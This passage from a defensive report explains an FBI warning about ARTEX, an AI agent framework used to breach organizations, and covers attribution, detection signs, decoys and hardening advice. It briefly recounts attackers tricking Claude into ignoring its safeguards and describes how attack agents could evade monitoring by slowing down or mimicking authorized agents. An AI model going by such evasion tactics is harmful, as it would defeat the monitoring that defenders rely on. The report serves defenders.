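| Agriculture Department networks | Breach | Officials suspect ARTEX |
| Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice, federal courts | Breaches disclosed in recent weeks | None in Greig's report |
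| Optimizely, a website tool | Malicious code on customers' websites | An FBI official sees no connection |
| NSA, JPMorgan Chase, Outlook, US flights | Outages in mid-November | An FBI official sees no connection |

The last two rows rest on a firmer statement than the earlier absence of any official link. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) reports that an FBI official said ARTEX did not appear to have any connection to these problems. Several of them had ordinary explanations. The halt to flights followed a technical upgrade, and the National Security Agency (NSA) said its systems had failed during scheduled maintenance. The Optimizely case was a real attack, but its happening in the same week as the warning doesn't show that AI was involved. Stanton reports that hackers used a flaw in the product to put malicious code on websites associated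 with at least 178 organizations, including CNN and Zoom.

CISA named no victims in its alert, so the alert doesn't supply the information missing from the table. It also doesn't confirm the CIA breach, because it refers to "Federal Civilian Executive Branch" agencies, a category that generally excludes the military and the spy agencies.

The breach of the police database may explain why the FBI added law enforcement to its list of targets in the PSA, which came out the day after the Times report. The FBI has not connected the two. If they are connected, the bureau was warning the public about a kind of attack it had suffered itself, and it probably knows much more than it has published.

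### Who is behind the attacks?

The PSA names no country. The officials who spoke to the Times increasingly suspect hackers linked to China, but the US government had not officially confirmed this, and Beijing denied it. When asked about the South Korean attacks in October, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning denied any knowledge of them.

News reports differ in how firmly they attribute the breaches to China-linked hackers. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) opens by calling the hackers suspects. The headline of Constantin (2026), *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, states the attribution as fact. The article also quotes a fellow of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, who says China's hackers are "often some of the first" to use new tools. That makes the suspicion more plausible, but it isn't evidence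 about these particular breaches.

The officials are "quite confident" about who attacked the CIA's system, but they call the use of ARTEX against the FBI's database only likely. Identifying the attacker doesn't establish which tool was used, or the reverse, because anyone can download ARTEX and rent a Chinese model to run it. Microsoft warned that many unrelated actors use the tool, so, as Todd notes, finding it is weak evidence of who is behind an attack. Its users include criminals. The FBI's indicators cover a financially motivated campaign that Microsoft calls Storm-3358, which was still active on 6 November.

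Attribution therefore has to rest on evidence other than the software. In the ConnectWise case, Microsoft found that some of the IP addresses ConnectWise had published matched those from its own investigations of Storm-0940. That is reasonable evidence, though attackers can share or rent the same servers. The officials' evidence against China in the federal breaches may be stronger, since intelligence agencies have sources that companies lack, but none of it is public.

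The FBI named no attacker in its December warning, although the CIA and the FBI's own database were among the reported victims. A general reluctance to blame China doesn't explain this. On 8 October, the FBI and nine other agencies, from seven countries in all, issued *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026). The advisory names a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, as having enabled the attackers in a separate campaign, which used automated scanners and large networks of hijacked machines. In December, the FBI may have decided that a notice about defences was the wrong place for an accusation. Naming a culprit is also less necessary in a warning about a whole class of tools, because the advice is the same whoever the attacker is.

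### How new is this?

The first well-known case dates from September 2025, when the AI company Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out intrusions. They tried to get into roughly 30 organizations around the world and succeeded in a small number of cases, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. ChannelLife reports that people selected the targets, tricked Claude into ignoring its safeguards, and then handed the operation over to an AI-driven framework.

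The 2026 campaigns follow the same outline on a larger scale. Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organizations, and Storm-0940 targeted hundreds. The attackers also depend less on any one AI company. The group in Anthropic's case had to get around the safeguards of a product that Anthropic could monitor and report on, whereas ARTEX users can switch models. The success rate does not seem to have changed much. A "small number" out of 30 is too vague to compare properly with nine out of 200, but in both cases the attackers seem to have breached only a minority of their targets.

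Google's tracker of 16 November is the best evidence that the trend extends beyond ARTEX and beyond one or two Chinese groups. Its analysts write in the subtitle that agentic attacks have crossed "a significant threshold", and their cases include the Russian-speaking hackers and the aerospace attacks already described. Amazon reported in late November that Chinese hackers had used Cairn to break into several Asian universities and had allegedly found a previously unknown software flaw in the process. That same week, Microsoft said that prominent Chinese state-backed groups had adopted ARTEX. The three companies each watch a different part of the Internet, so it is hard to dismiss the shift as one company's discovery.

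Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026) reports that the officials and experts cited by the Times mostly see the federal breaches as a precursor to a rapidly intensifying threat. Their forecast may be right, but the campaigns so far support it better on the number of targets than on the rate of success.

### How much depends on companies that sell defences?

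Nearly every number on these campaigns comes from companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Google, which sell products meant to stop such attacks. Alarming reports help advertise those products. Outsiders can't easily check the findings because the companies keep the login records and agent transcripts. The FBI's documents aren't fully independent evidence, since the FLASH cites outside research throughout, including for its claims about speed and the South Korean data.

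Still, the companies have published a lot that weakens their own sales pitch. Microsoft disclosed that most of the targeting failed and that nearly all of the password attempts hit locked accounts. CrowdStrike reported nine confirmed break-ins alongside its headline figure of 200 targets. A company that wanted only to scare its customers would have left these details out. The detailed counts deserve more trust than the companies' summaries and the headlines others wrote from them, where the exaggeration tends to appear. One summary sentence, for example, paired 2,250 tenants with a rate from a failed attack.

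The companies have strong evidence of the attacks' scale. Several of them, with different products and customers, have independently seen small groups attack hundreds of organizations within weeks, and CISA's own casework supports this. Their evidence on speed is weaker, because the reports offer little to compare the three-hour figure with. Storm-0940 was already quick before it had ARTEX. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) describes how the group got stolen passwords from a covert network and sometimes used them the same day. AI agents have very likely shortened the steps after login, but showing by how much would require published times for similar intrusions from before and after the group adopted ARTEX.

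## How can defenders recognize these attacks?

The PSA describes two kinds of sign that defenders can look for. The first is what an intruder does on a network and how quickly, and the second is the names and addresses that particular attackers have left behind. An organization can search its records for these names and addresses within hours, but attackers can change them almost as fast. Behaviour is harder to change, but it is also harder to distinguish from ordinary automated traffic.

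### How the agents behave

The FBI lists fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of new credentials as general signs of these attacks. They would show up mainly as a lack of pauses in a server's log, which records activity on the server. For example, a corrected request might follow an error within a second, or a newly found password might be used on another system within the same minute. A person could take the same steps but could hardly take them that quickly.

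For ARTEX in particular, the FBI also lists sudden bursts of traffic, automated scanning, accounts created within seconds, and rapid calls to several application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to exchange data. The FBI notes that other agentic frameworks also make rapid API calls, so these calls can help defenders detect an agent but not identify it as ARTEX.

The agents can generate so much activity that defenders who monitor their networks would find it hard to miss. In cases the FBI describes in its FLASH, the agents sent more than 500 requests in search of hidden web directories and listed over 110,000 objects, such as user accounts and computers, in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a network.

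Some of the PSA's "Network and Behavioral Indicators" are less useful for detection than the heading suggests, because they include scripts and saved replies on the attackers' servers, where a victim can't see them. They still show defenders where to look, since the scripts tested login pages, email servers and APIs, and the attackers collected information about an Oracle personnel system.

### How long the fingerprints last

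The word "artex" may appear in file names or in the user agent, the label a program sends to a server to identify itself. The FBI gives the example "artex-auth-pentest". Servers normally can't verify this label, so an operator can change it to anything. The FBI warns that attackers may do this after the early scanning, and that the new label may contain the target's domain name or words such as "authorized" and "security-scan". A busy analyst could mistake this traffic for a test the company had ordered.

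The word "artex" in a log is good evidence that someone ran ARTEX, because few other programs have a reason to send it. That person may be an authorized tester, however. The word's absence is much weaker evidence that there was no attack, because the attacker may have changed the label or used a renamed copy or another framework. The security consultancy TrustedSec calls a default user agent "a starting signal rather than a durable boundary" in *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*. Defenders should also search the logs from the weeks before a suspected break-in, since the original label is most likely to appear during the early scanning.

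The 102 IP addresses go out of date as cloud providers reassign them. The FBI says organizations should check an address against current traffic records or other intelligence before blocking it.

The list would also have covered less than 3% of the roughly 4,200 ARTEX consoles that Intezer found online in late November, even if every address on it had belonged to one of them. Attackers can also strike from addresses other than the one that hosts their console. Cisco Talos found that these frameworks use residential proxies, which send traffic through home Internet connections. Blocking one of these connections cuts off a household, and the attacker can switch to another.

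The addresses are more useful for checking past logins. If someone logged in from one of them in October, the organization should investigate, even if someone else has the address now.

### Speed against stealth

The FBI says in the FLASH that ARTEX produces "forensically noisy traffic" that may set off alerts, but that ARTEX may reach its objective before defenders can coordinate a response. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise says these tools trade stealth for speed. *StealthBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do offensive security work, found that current agents also systematically fail to stay hidden, and that they make exactly the mistakes monitoring should detect.

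An attack that sets off alarms can still succeed if nobody acts on them in time. Zorz quotes Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, who says an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a production system offline can still take an hour. An attacker who steals data within minutes of getting in would be finished by then.

However, each noisy, failed attempt that the attacker has to repeat gives defenders another chance to notice the intrusion and end it. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting attack agents, cite modelling in which even modest improvements in detection sharply reduce an attacker's likelihood of success.

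TrustedSec notes that attackers can also draw less attention by giving up some speed and breadth. Their behaviour is hard to disguise without slowing down, but those in no hurry may be willing to do so. The agent on Amazon's decoy acted about once every eight seconds. At one action every five minutes, its 94 steps would take just under eight hours, and there would be no burst to detect. An operator could run dozens of such slow attacks at once and lose little overall.

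In May 2026, two months before the release of ARTEX, Mittelsteadt and colleagues predicted that agents would stay below the thresholds that trigger monitoring alerts, blend in with an organization's authorized AI agents, and vary their behaviour so much that detection based on known patterns would soon stop working. The campaigns that security companies documented in the autumn were mostly much cruder. Almost all of Storm-0940's password guesses, for example, hit locked accounts. But noisy campaigns are also the easiest to find, so quieter ones may be missing from the record.

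### CISA's advice on detection

CISA says the frameworks use familiar techniques, so organizations' existing detection rules should still catch some of the activity. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) supports this, naming six hacking groups that have used the tool to speed up what they already did, including network reconnaissance, attacks on credentials and the exploitation of web applications.

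CISA advises organizations to copy their logs to a separate central system that defenders monitor and protect from tampering. An intruder with administrator control over a machine can delete the logs stored on it, but not a well-protected copy elsewhere. A central system also shows patterns that no single machine can, such as an attacker trying one stolen password on ten systems, each of which may record only a single login. When an attack finishes before anyone responds, the logs may be the only way to find out what the attacker took.

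CISA also tells defenders to watch for bursts of activity and disabled security tools. A disabled tool is probably the more telling sign, since few users have a reason to switch one off, though IT staff sometimes do so during an upgrade. But this sign tends to come late, because an attacker usually needs administrator control to turn off security software. An agent may not need to disable anything if it can find machines without security software, as ARTEX agents have tried to do. Defenders need to know which of their machines are unprotected and, ideally, reduce their number.

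CISA also advises defenders to look for outgoing traffic that departs from a system's normal operations, because the frameworks may connect to outside services while they exploit a flaw or copy data out. For example, a web server that usually just answers visitors would rarely need to send gigabytes to an unfamiliar address at night. To notice this, an organization has to know what each system normally does. It generally won't see the agent's calls to its language model, because those go out from the attacker's server.

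### Harmless activity that looks the same

Most of these signs have innocent counterparts, and a defender usually needs some fact from outside the traffic to tell the two apart.

| Sign | Harmless activity that can look the same | What can help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of scanning | Vulnerability scanners, search engines, researchers who map the Internet | Whether the organization ordered a scan, and whether login attempts follow |
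| Quick new attempts after a failed request | Software that retries after an error | Simple retries repeat the same request, while an agent changes it |
| Rapid calls to several APIs | Backup, billing and reporting software | A new source address, or a request the software has never made before |
| Immediate use of a new credential | A system that replaces its keys on a schedule | Whether the right system is using the key |
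| Several accounts created within seconds | A school or company adding new people | Matching enrolment or personnel records |
| "Authorized" in the user agent | A real penetration test | A written agreement with dates and source addresses |

In the ConnectWise case, Storm-0940 blended in with business software by signing in with the backup service's own credentials. Backup software normally reads large amounts of customer data quickly, so a rule that looked only for rapid API calls might have flagged the real service every night. The attackers also changed privileged roles in some tenants, which should have stood out more because a backup service rarely needs to do that.

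Authorized testers are even harder to distinguish from attackers, since they may run the same tools. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), by researchers from Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University and the company Gray Swan AI, tested AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The agents' advantages included systematic enumeration (listing what is on the network) and exploiting several weaknesses in parallel. These behaviours are close to those in the PSA, but the agents had permission, which defenders can't see in network traffic.

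TrustedSec suggests that organizations set clear rules for testers, covering which systems allow automated tests, how fast the tests may run and who can approve an exception. Traffic that breaks the rules then deserves attention, whoever sent it. The firm also says that many security teams used to block sources that scanned them repeatedly, but came to accept the scanning as background noise. It thinks bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, helped make this normal. In organizations with that habit, hostile scanning may be logged but never investigated.

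### Has anyone measured how well the signs work?

No published test seems to show how often the PSA's signs catch a real attack, or how often they flag harmless activity (the false-positive rate). The false-positive rate matters a great deal because harmless traffic is so much more common than attacks. If a company saw 10,000 harmless bursts of automated requests a day and a detection rule wrongly flagged 1% of them, its staff would have 100 false alarms to check daily, even if a real attack came only once a month. If the rule also locked accounts automatically, every false alarm could interrupt someone's work.

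Researchers don't yet know whether AI agents can be recognized at all. According to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), an October paper on verifying agents on the web, it is still unclear whether their traffic differs observably from that of people and traditional bots. In May, Mittelsteadt and colleagues called knowledge of attack agents' signatures "almost entirely lacking". A defender who sees fast, adaptive requests can reasonably suspect an agent but can't be sure from those requests alone. This uncertainty usually matters little for the first response, since a stolen password needs revoking whether a person, a script or an agent is using it.

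Some of the best detection results so far come from decoys. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built fake services that offer something an intruder wants, such as access keys, but first require the visitor to do something that helps identify its AI model or control software. One decoy requires a written explanation of a change, because models differ in how they write. Another delays its response to measure how long the visitor's software waits before timing out. The researchers identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time and, in a separate test, the correct control software out of four 92% of the time. When they instructed agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still helped to identify the model.

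These figures measure how well Pasquini and colleagues could identify which agent was attacking, not how well the PSA's signs distinguish attackers from other visitors. Decoys make that distinction easier because employees and business software have little reason to touch one, though an authorized scanner might. But attackers can learn to avoid decoys. In earlier work that Pasquini and colleagues cite, an attack agent recognized 97% of open-source decoys when its instructions included specific clues, compared with 19% without them.

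*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports a false-alarm figure for a related problem, finding AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. The detector flagged none of nine harmless test cases, three of which behaved just like agents, though an earlier version had mistaken ordinary developer activity for an agent. Nine cases are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 28% of harmless activity would still flag none of nine independent cases about one time in twenty.

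## Which Internet-facing systems does the FBI want hardened, and how?

The FBI wants organizations to harden all their Internet-facing systems, especially those their security staff rarely look at. In the FLASH, the FBI said ARTEX "excels at" finding and exploiting peripheral systems, such as supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, employee and sales tools, legacy services, and applications that business units built for themselves. Three weeks later, the FBI repeated almost the same list in the PSA to show organizations what to check.

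### Why neglected systems are losing their cover

Neglected systems used to have some protection because attackers have limited time and usually spent it on more interesting targets than a parts supplier's order form. If a person needs an hour to test one application properly, testing a company's 200 exposed applications would take five working weeks, so most of them would probably never be tested. AI agents can test many applications at the same time, and each extra one costs only some more calls to a cheap model.

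Automated scanners have searched the whole Internet for years, but they mostly look for known flaws in known products. A portal that a company wrote for itself can have flaws that aren't in any database, and finding them usually took a person who would try something, read the reply and try again. Several entry points in the FLASH are typical of such software, including web services that never check who is making a request and administrator passwords that developers left in code every visitor's browser downloads. Updates don't help much with these flaws. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, whom Todd quotes, points out that no vendor ships a patch for a password in a company's own code.

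An obscure web address does little to hide a system either. The FBI connects the IP addresses in the PSA to the collection of data from Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that websites use to encrypt their traffic. A supplier portal can appear by name in these logs even if no other page links to it.

The FBI supports its claim about peripheral systems with a single outside source, but Canada's cyber agency has reached a similar view. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) warns that these tools let attackers choose targets by "what is exposed and vulnerable", which puts organizations of all sizes at more risk. The agency knows of servers running ARTEX that have targeted Canadian organizations in several sectors for months, though it notes that being targeted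 doesn't mean an organization was breached.

### Finding and removing exposed systems

The PSA's first practical step is an inventory of every Internet-facing application. Staff can't protect or switch off a system they have forgotten. They can start with the public certificate logs, because attackers start there too, and then check cloud bills and supplier contracts. Hogue-Spears would also test each application's logins and permissions regularly and give it a named owner. He argues that if nobody knows who owns the partner portal, its flaws go unfixed.

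The next step is to take offline any system that doesn't need to be on the Internet. This blocks every attack that begins with a direct connection to the system, including attacks on undiscovered flaws, which can't be patched. It doesn't stop an intruder who comes in through another system or a supplier with standing access.

### Protecting consoles and publishing tools

Systems that have to stay online usually don't need their controls open to everyone. The FBI wants organizations to restrict access to cloud administration consoles, the management pages of network devices, backup platforms, and the consoles that control groups of virtual machines. It wants staff to reach them only from trusted networks, over private connections or through a dedicated route for administrators.

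An attacker who guesses or steals an administrator's password can then no longer use it from anywhere. They first have to get into the trusted network, which takes time and gives defenders another chance to notice them. But many companies let staff into their networks from outside through virtual private networks (VPNs), and the FLASH lists stolen VPN settings among the ways attackers got access.

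Publishing tools, which developers use to put new code on a live site, need similar protection. Anyone who controls one can often run their own code on the server without finding a flaw in the application. The FBI saw attackers do this through Kudu, a deployment tool in Microsoft's Azure cloud. In another case, AI agents used exposed cloud credentials to alter a company's system for distributing its iPhone app. Stolen publishing credentials can therefore put customers at risk too.

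The FBI therefore says only authorized people and systems should have these credentials. It also tells organizations to disable basic authentication for publishing where they don't need it. Basic authentication sends a username and password with each request and generally doesn't support a second proof of identity, so a leaked password is enough to get in. Disabling it forces developers to use a stronger login but can break old scripts that support no other method. The FBI's qualification, "where not required", allows exceptions for those scripts, but an organization that makes exceptions freely will remain vulnerable to leaked passwords.

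In the PSA, the FBI also says to allow access to "source code management (SCM)" only from approved management networks. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Weaponizing ARTEX AI Framework to Launch Autonomous Cyberattacks* (Eswar, 2026) lists the corresponding item in the FLASH as "Kudu/SCM", so the FBI probably means Azure's deployment pages as well as code repositories, and it makes sense to restrict both.

### Other measures in the FLASH

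Eswar and Todd also recount several narrower measures from the FLASH:

- **Limit how fast anyone can look up records in sequence.** Some portals show a record to whoever enters its number. An agent making 100 requests a second could copy 50,000 records in just over eight minutes, but at ten a minute it would need three and a half days. The limit buys time without fixing the flaw, and it works better per account than per address, because attackers can switch addresses.
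- **Grant outside applications as few permissions as possible.** When a company connects a backup or calendar service to its cloud, it approves a list of permissions, and a thief who takes over the service gets all of them.
- **Watch for new credentials on existing applications.** With these, attackers can return even after the company changes the original ones.
- **Check applications' logins separately from people's.** Microsoft's login service records the two in different logs. The FBI advises searching by an application's ID instead of its display name, presumably because an attacker can copy a name.
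- **Investigate unexpected traffic to AI models.** This sign should appear only if attackers run the agent inside the victim's network, instead of on their own server, or use the victim's AI account, which may also produce an odd bill.

The FBI also warns against deleting a compromised application as a first response, because the evidence may go with it.

### Why stolen machine credentials are hard to notice

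The FBI says in the PSA that attackers are bypassing traditional malware and taking over service accounts and tokens that "blend into normal business operations". A person's 3 a.m. login from another continent looks suspicious, but a billing program may run at that hour every night and read thousands of files without going through a login page. If an attacker uses the program's key, there may be no malicious file for antivirus software to find, and a security team that reviews only people's logins could miss the intrusion.

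These keys are often easy to find because developers put them in code for convenience and then forget them, even at organizations that should know better. In May 2026 a CISA contractor posted credentials for the agency's government cloud accounts in a public repository, according to TJS Security Command Center's *CISA Contractor Exposed AWS GovCloud Credentials and DevSecOps Pipeline Details* (2026), which relays a report by Krebs on Security. Attackers use ARTEX to search shared code for such credentials, according to Jones's *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (2026). Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust told Todd that ARTEX is "logging in with keys it finds lying around".

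The FBI recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, which limit how long a thief can use a stolen token and what the thief can do with it.

### A permanent key and a 15-minute token

Suppose an attacker breaks into a server at 10:00 and copies two credentials for the same cloud account. One is a permanent key, and the other is a token the server received at 10:00 that expires at 10:15.

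| When the thief acts | Permanent key | 15-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:01 | Works | Works, within its permissions |
| Monday evening | Works | Has expired |
| 30 days later, if nobody has noticed the theft | Works | Has expired |
| At any time, while the thief controls the server | Works | The thief can request a new token |
| After using it to create an administrator account | The new account survives if the company cancels the key | The new account survives the expiry, if the token allowed its creation |

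Over those 30 days, the thief can use the permanent key for 2,880 times as long as the 15-minute token. If the thief takes the token at a random moment, it has only seven and a half minutes left on average.

That is very little time for a thief who finds the token in an old file or buys it, but it may be enough for an agent. The agent on Amazon's decoy performed its 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, which is less than the life of a fresh token. At the same pace, it would have performed about 55 actions in seven and a half minutes.

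Against an attacker this fast, a token's permissions matter more than its expiry. If a stolen token can only add files to one backup folder, the thief can fill that folder with junk but can't use the token to read email or create an account. A 15-minute token with administrator rights still gives the thief ample time to create a second administrator account.

Short-lived tokens are also vulnerable at renewal, because software often proves its identity with a longer-lived secret when it requests a new one. A thief who copies that secret can request tokens too, so the 15-minute limit gives almost no protection. Some cloud providers avoid this problem by vouching for the machine itself, which leaves no secret to copy. An intruder who controls the machine can still request tokens from it, but should lose that ability when the company isolates it. The services that issue tokens also need protection.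 The FLASH describes attackers who forged an administrator's token with authentication keys that the victim had not replaced.

Short-lived tokens would have done little to stop the ConnectWise attackers unless the company had also protected the credentials its backup applications used to sign in. Customers couldn't change those credentials, but narrower permissions might have prevented the changes to privileged roles in some tenants. Narrower permissions would have done less to protect the data, because a backup service has to read whatever it copies.

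### How the advice from CISA, Canada and the UK compares

CISA also recommends first reducing the number of Internet-facing systems. If an organization can't take a system offline, CISA suggests compensating controls, which could mean putting an old system behind a gateway that requires a modern login before passing any traffic to it.

In its alert, CISA also asks organizations to adopt phishing-resistant multifactor authentication and drop older login methods. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Phishing-resistant kinds, such as passkeys and hardware keys, respond only to the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything that works elsewhere. They would also defeat password spraying like Storm-0940's, because a correctly guessed password would no longer be enough to log in. These methods protect people's accounts but not those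 used by software, so organizations also need to follow the advice on machine credentials.

The alert then covers least privilege and segmentation, which limit what an attacker can do after getting in. Least privilege means each account and program has only the permissions it needs. CISA applies this to public-facing devices and the accounts that applications use. Segmentation divides a network into zones with barriers between them. In a well-segmented network, an intruder who takes over a supplier portal still can't connect to the payroll server, no matter how quickly their agent works.

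The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) came out in late October, nearly three weeks before the FLASH, and its list is much the same. It advises organizations to patch Internet-facing systems promptly, remove services they no longer need, and review the access they have given to third-party cloud applications. It also recommends keeping tested backups offline or otherwise protected, which CISA's alert doesn't include. Backups matter a great deal if an intruder deletes files or encrypts them for ransom, though they don't prevent intrusions or undo data theft.

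The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sums up its view in the title of its guidance, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that the agency has seen attackers try an organization's Internet-facing services "in quick succession" since September. The agents use common security tools, and none of the weaknesses are new. Some attacks gave the attackers a foothold, while others caused downtime, so leaving a fragile old service online can harm an organization even if nobody steals anything through it.

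### Is this old advice?

An experienced administrator may find almost nothing new in this advice. WA SOC's *Defending Continuous Integration Continuous Delivery* (2023), a notice from the Western Australian government's security centre, passed on advice from the US National Security Agency and CISA to minimize long-term credentials and apply least privilege more than three years before the PSA. If organizations ignored the advice then, another notice may not change much.

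The agencies agree that the advice is old. *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* (Geller, 2026) reports CISA as saying that the frameworks change how urgently companies need protections, not which ones they need. The Canadian bulletin also says agentic AI makes established practices more important rather than obsolete. The weaknesses are old too. In the joint advisory of 8 October on a separate Chinese campaign, the FBI and its partners list eight flaws that the hackers exploited, four of which have identifiers from 2016 or earlier.

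This reply makes a convincing case that the measures work. Ordinary defences, such as account lockouts and security software, often stopped attackers who encountered them. But that doesn't show how much safer an organization becomes by following the whole list, and none of the agencies gives a figure.

The reply is weaker on why organizations would act now when they didn't before. Many left old systems alone because an attack seemed too unlikely to justify the expense. Agents make an attack more likely, so that decision is now harder to defend. But higher risk doesn't by itself increase an organization's budget. In *Cyber chief*, the UK's NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving long-standing weaknesses exposed and calls for urgent investment.

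### What it costs legacy systems and small operators

Taking a system offline causes little disruption if nobody uses it, but many exposed systems do something useful. After Canada's government found unauthorized activity on its networks, apparently by hackers with AI tools, it warned that some public web pages might go offline while staff applied patches, according to The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026). A national government can usually offer another page or a phone line, but a small clinic may have no substitute for its only patient portal.

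Legacy systems are even harder to secure, because some can't support modern logins or short-lived tokens and their makers may no longer issue patches. In September 2026 the Canadian agency warned that attackers were using AI to find and attack industrial control systems exposed to the Internet, including ones in water and energy facilities. Operators often keep such equipment for decades and can't easily shut it down to upgrade it. Putting it behind a gateway or on a separate network is usually more realistic than replacing it.

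Small organizations also lack people. In *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis*, Geller (2026) lists funding constraints, regulatory failures and industry consolidation among the causes of serious hacking risks in US healthcare. In *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), the federal health preparedness agency ASPR recommends a shorter list of measures for providers with limited resources: multifactor authentication, an asset inventory, timely patching and an incident response plan.

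Some free help is available. In October, the US government launched a program that gives rural hospitals free cybersecurity help (Geller, 2026, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*). The FBI is running Countershift through all 55 of its field offices, according to Constantin, so many organizations will have one nearby, though advice won't cover the cost of new servers.

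Some of the measures also take much more work than others. A small operator can often switch off an unused service, block public access to a console or turn on multifactor authentication by changing existing settings. Short-lived tokens usually require changes to the software itself. An organization that buys all its software can ask its suppliers to add them, but until the suppliers do, it can only limit what each product is permitted to do.

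## Why does the FBI advise against working down severity lists?

Security teams usually know of more weaknesses than they can fix, so many fix the most severe ones first. In the PSA, the FBI tells organizations to remove the weaknesses that could lead an attacker to important systems or confidential data, "rather than simply working down generic severity lists". It gives this advice because AI-enabled attacks quickly chain several minor misconfigurations until the attacker has administrator control. A misconfiguration is an unsafe setting, such as a storage folder that anyone can read or an account with more permissions than it needs.

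The word "simply" leaves room for severity scores. CircleID reads the advice the same way, as a warning against relying solely on them.

*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a chain of this kind. Wiz, the cloud security company where McCarthy and Ramati work, tied one ARTEX campaign, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organizations between late October and mid-November. The attacker tried stolen credentials, public sign-up pages and openly readable storage, and most of these attempts seem to have failed. In the successful case, the attacker had a stolen login for private code. The victim's cloud trusted the system that builds software from that code, so the attacker could move from the build system into the cloud and collect more secrets. Meanwhile, the attacker used a stolen token with excessive permissions to obtain more tokens, and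 eventually gained administrator control of a whole group of machines.

McCarthy and Ramati mention no flaw in a software product at any of these steps. A team could have patched every scored vulnerability and still been open to this attack. Wiz sells tools that look for such weaknesses, so it has a commercial interest in this lesson, but the case closely matches the FBI's description.

### What a severity score leaves out

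The usual severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. It applies to flaws with a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The base score runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much harm they could do to the system's data and operation. Ease of exploitation depends, for example, on whether the attacker can work over a network and whether they need an account or a click from a user. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical.

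A flaw's CVSS base score is the same for every organization. It doesn't depend on whether the affected machine is online, what the machine connects to or whether anyone is attacking the flaw. CVSS has optional parts that adjust the score for current threats and local conditions, but somebody has to fill them in for each system, and many lists show only the base score. This is probably what the FBI means by "generic".

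Misconfigurations often have no CVSS score, because a CVE number normally identifies a flaw in a product, not one customer's settings. Some security tools rate settings on their own scales, but a team that works from a list of CVEs won't see those ratings.

A leaked key, for example, is a serious weakness without a severity score. *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (Markovic, 2026) describes a Stony Brook University study of 300 decoy Docker images, which are packages containing a program and everything it needs to run. An Amazon cloud key in one image was abused 7.86 seconds after the image went live.

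### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

Severity lists also get longer every year as the number of recorded flaws rises. CISA has cited AI's effect on how many flaws people find, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, so a team that works down the whole list spends most of its time on flaws that attackers ignore.

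Defenders have two main ways to find the small share of flaws that matters. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which began in 2021, lists flaws that attackers have already used. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days, based on evidence such as whether attack code is public.

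FIRST has compared EPSS with CVSS on about 139,000 flaws, using scores from October 2023 and the attacks of the following 30 days.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of those that attackers exploited | Share of all exploited flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 4.0% | 82.2% |
| Fix everything with an EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 65.2% | 63.2% |

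With the EPSS rule, a team does about a twentieth as much work as with the CVSS rule, and most of its effort goes to flaws that attackers use. But the EPSS rule misses more than a third of the exploited flaws, about twice the share that the CVSS rule misses. A hospital that can't tolerate a single break-in might reasonably choose a lower EPSS threshold and accept the extra work.

The comparison is also three years old. EPSS is trained on past attacks, and agents may make it worthwhile to attack flaws that attackers used to ignore. If so, its forecasts could be too low until its training data includes enough of the new attacks.

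The KEV catalogue doesn't depend on forecasts, but CISA can list a flaw only after someone has exploited it. Garrity says in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that evidence of exploitation is often available days, months or even years before CISA adds the flaw. He works for VulnCheck, a security company that sells vulnerability information and runs its own broader catalogue. Both catalogues and EPSS leave out misconfigurations because they cover only flaws with CVE numbers.

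### CISA's deadlines for federal agencies

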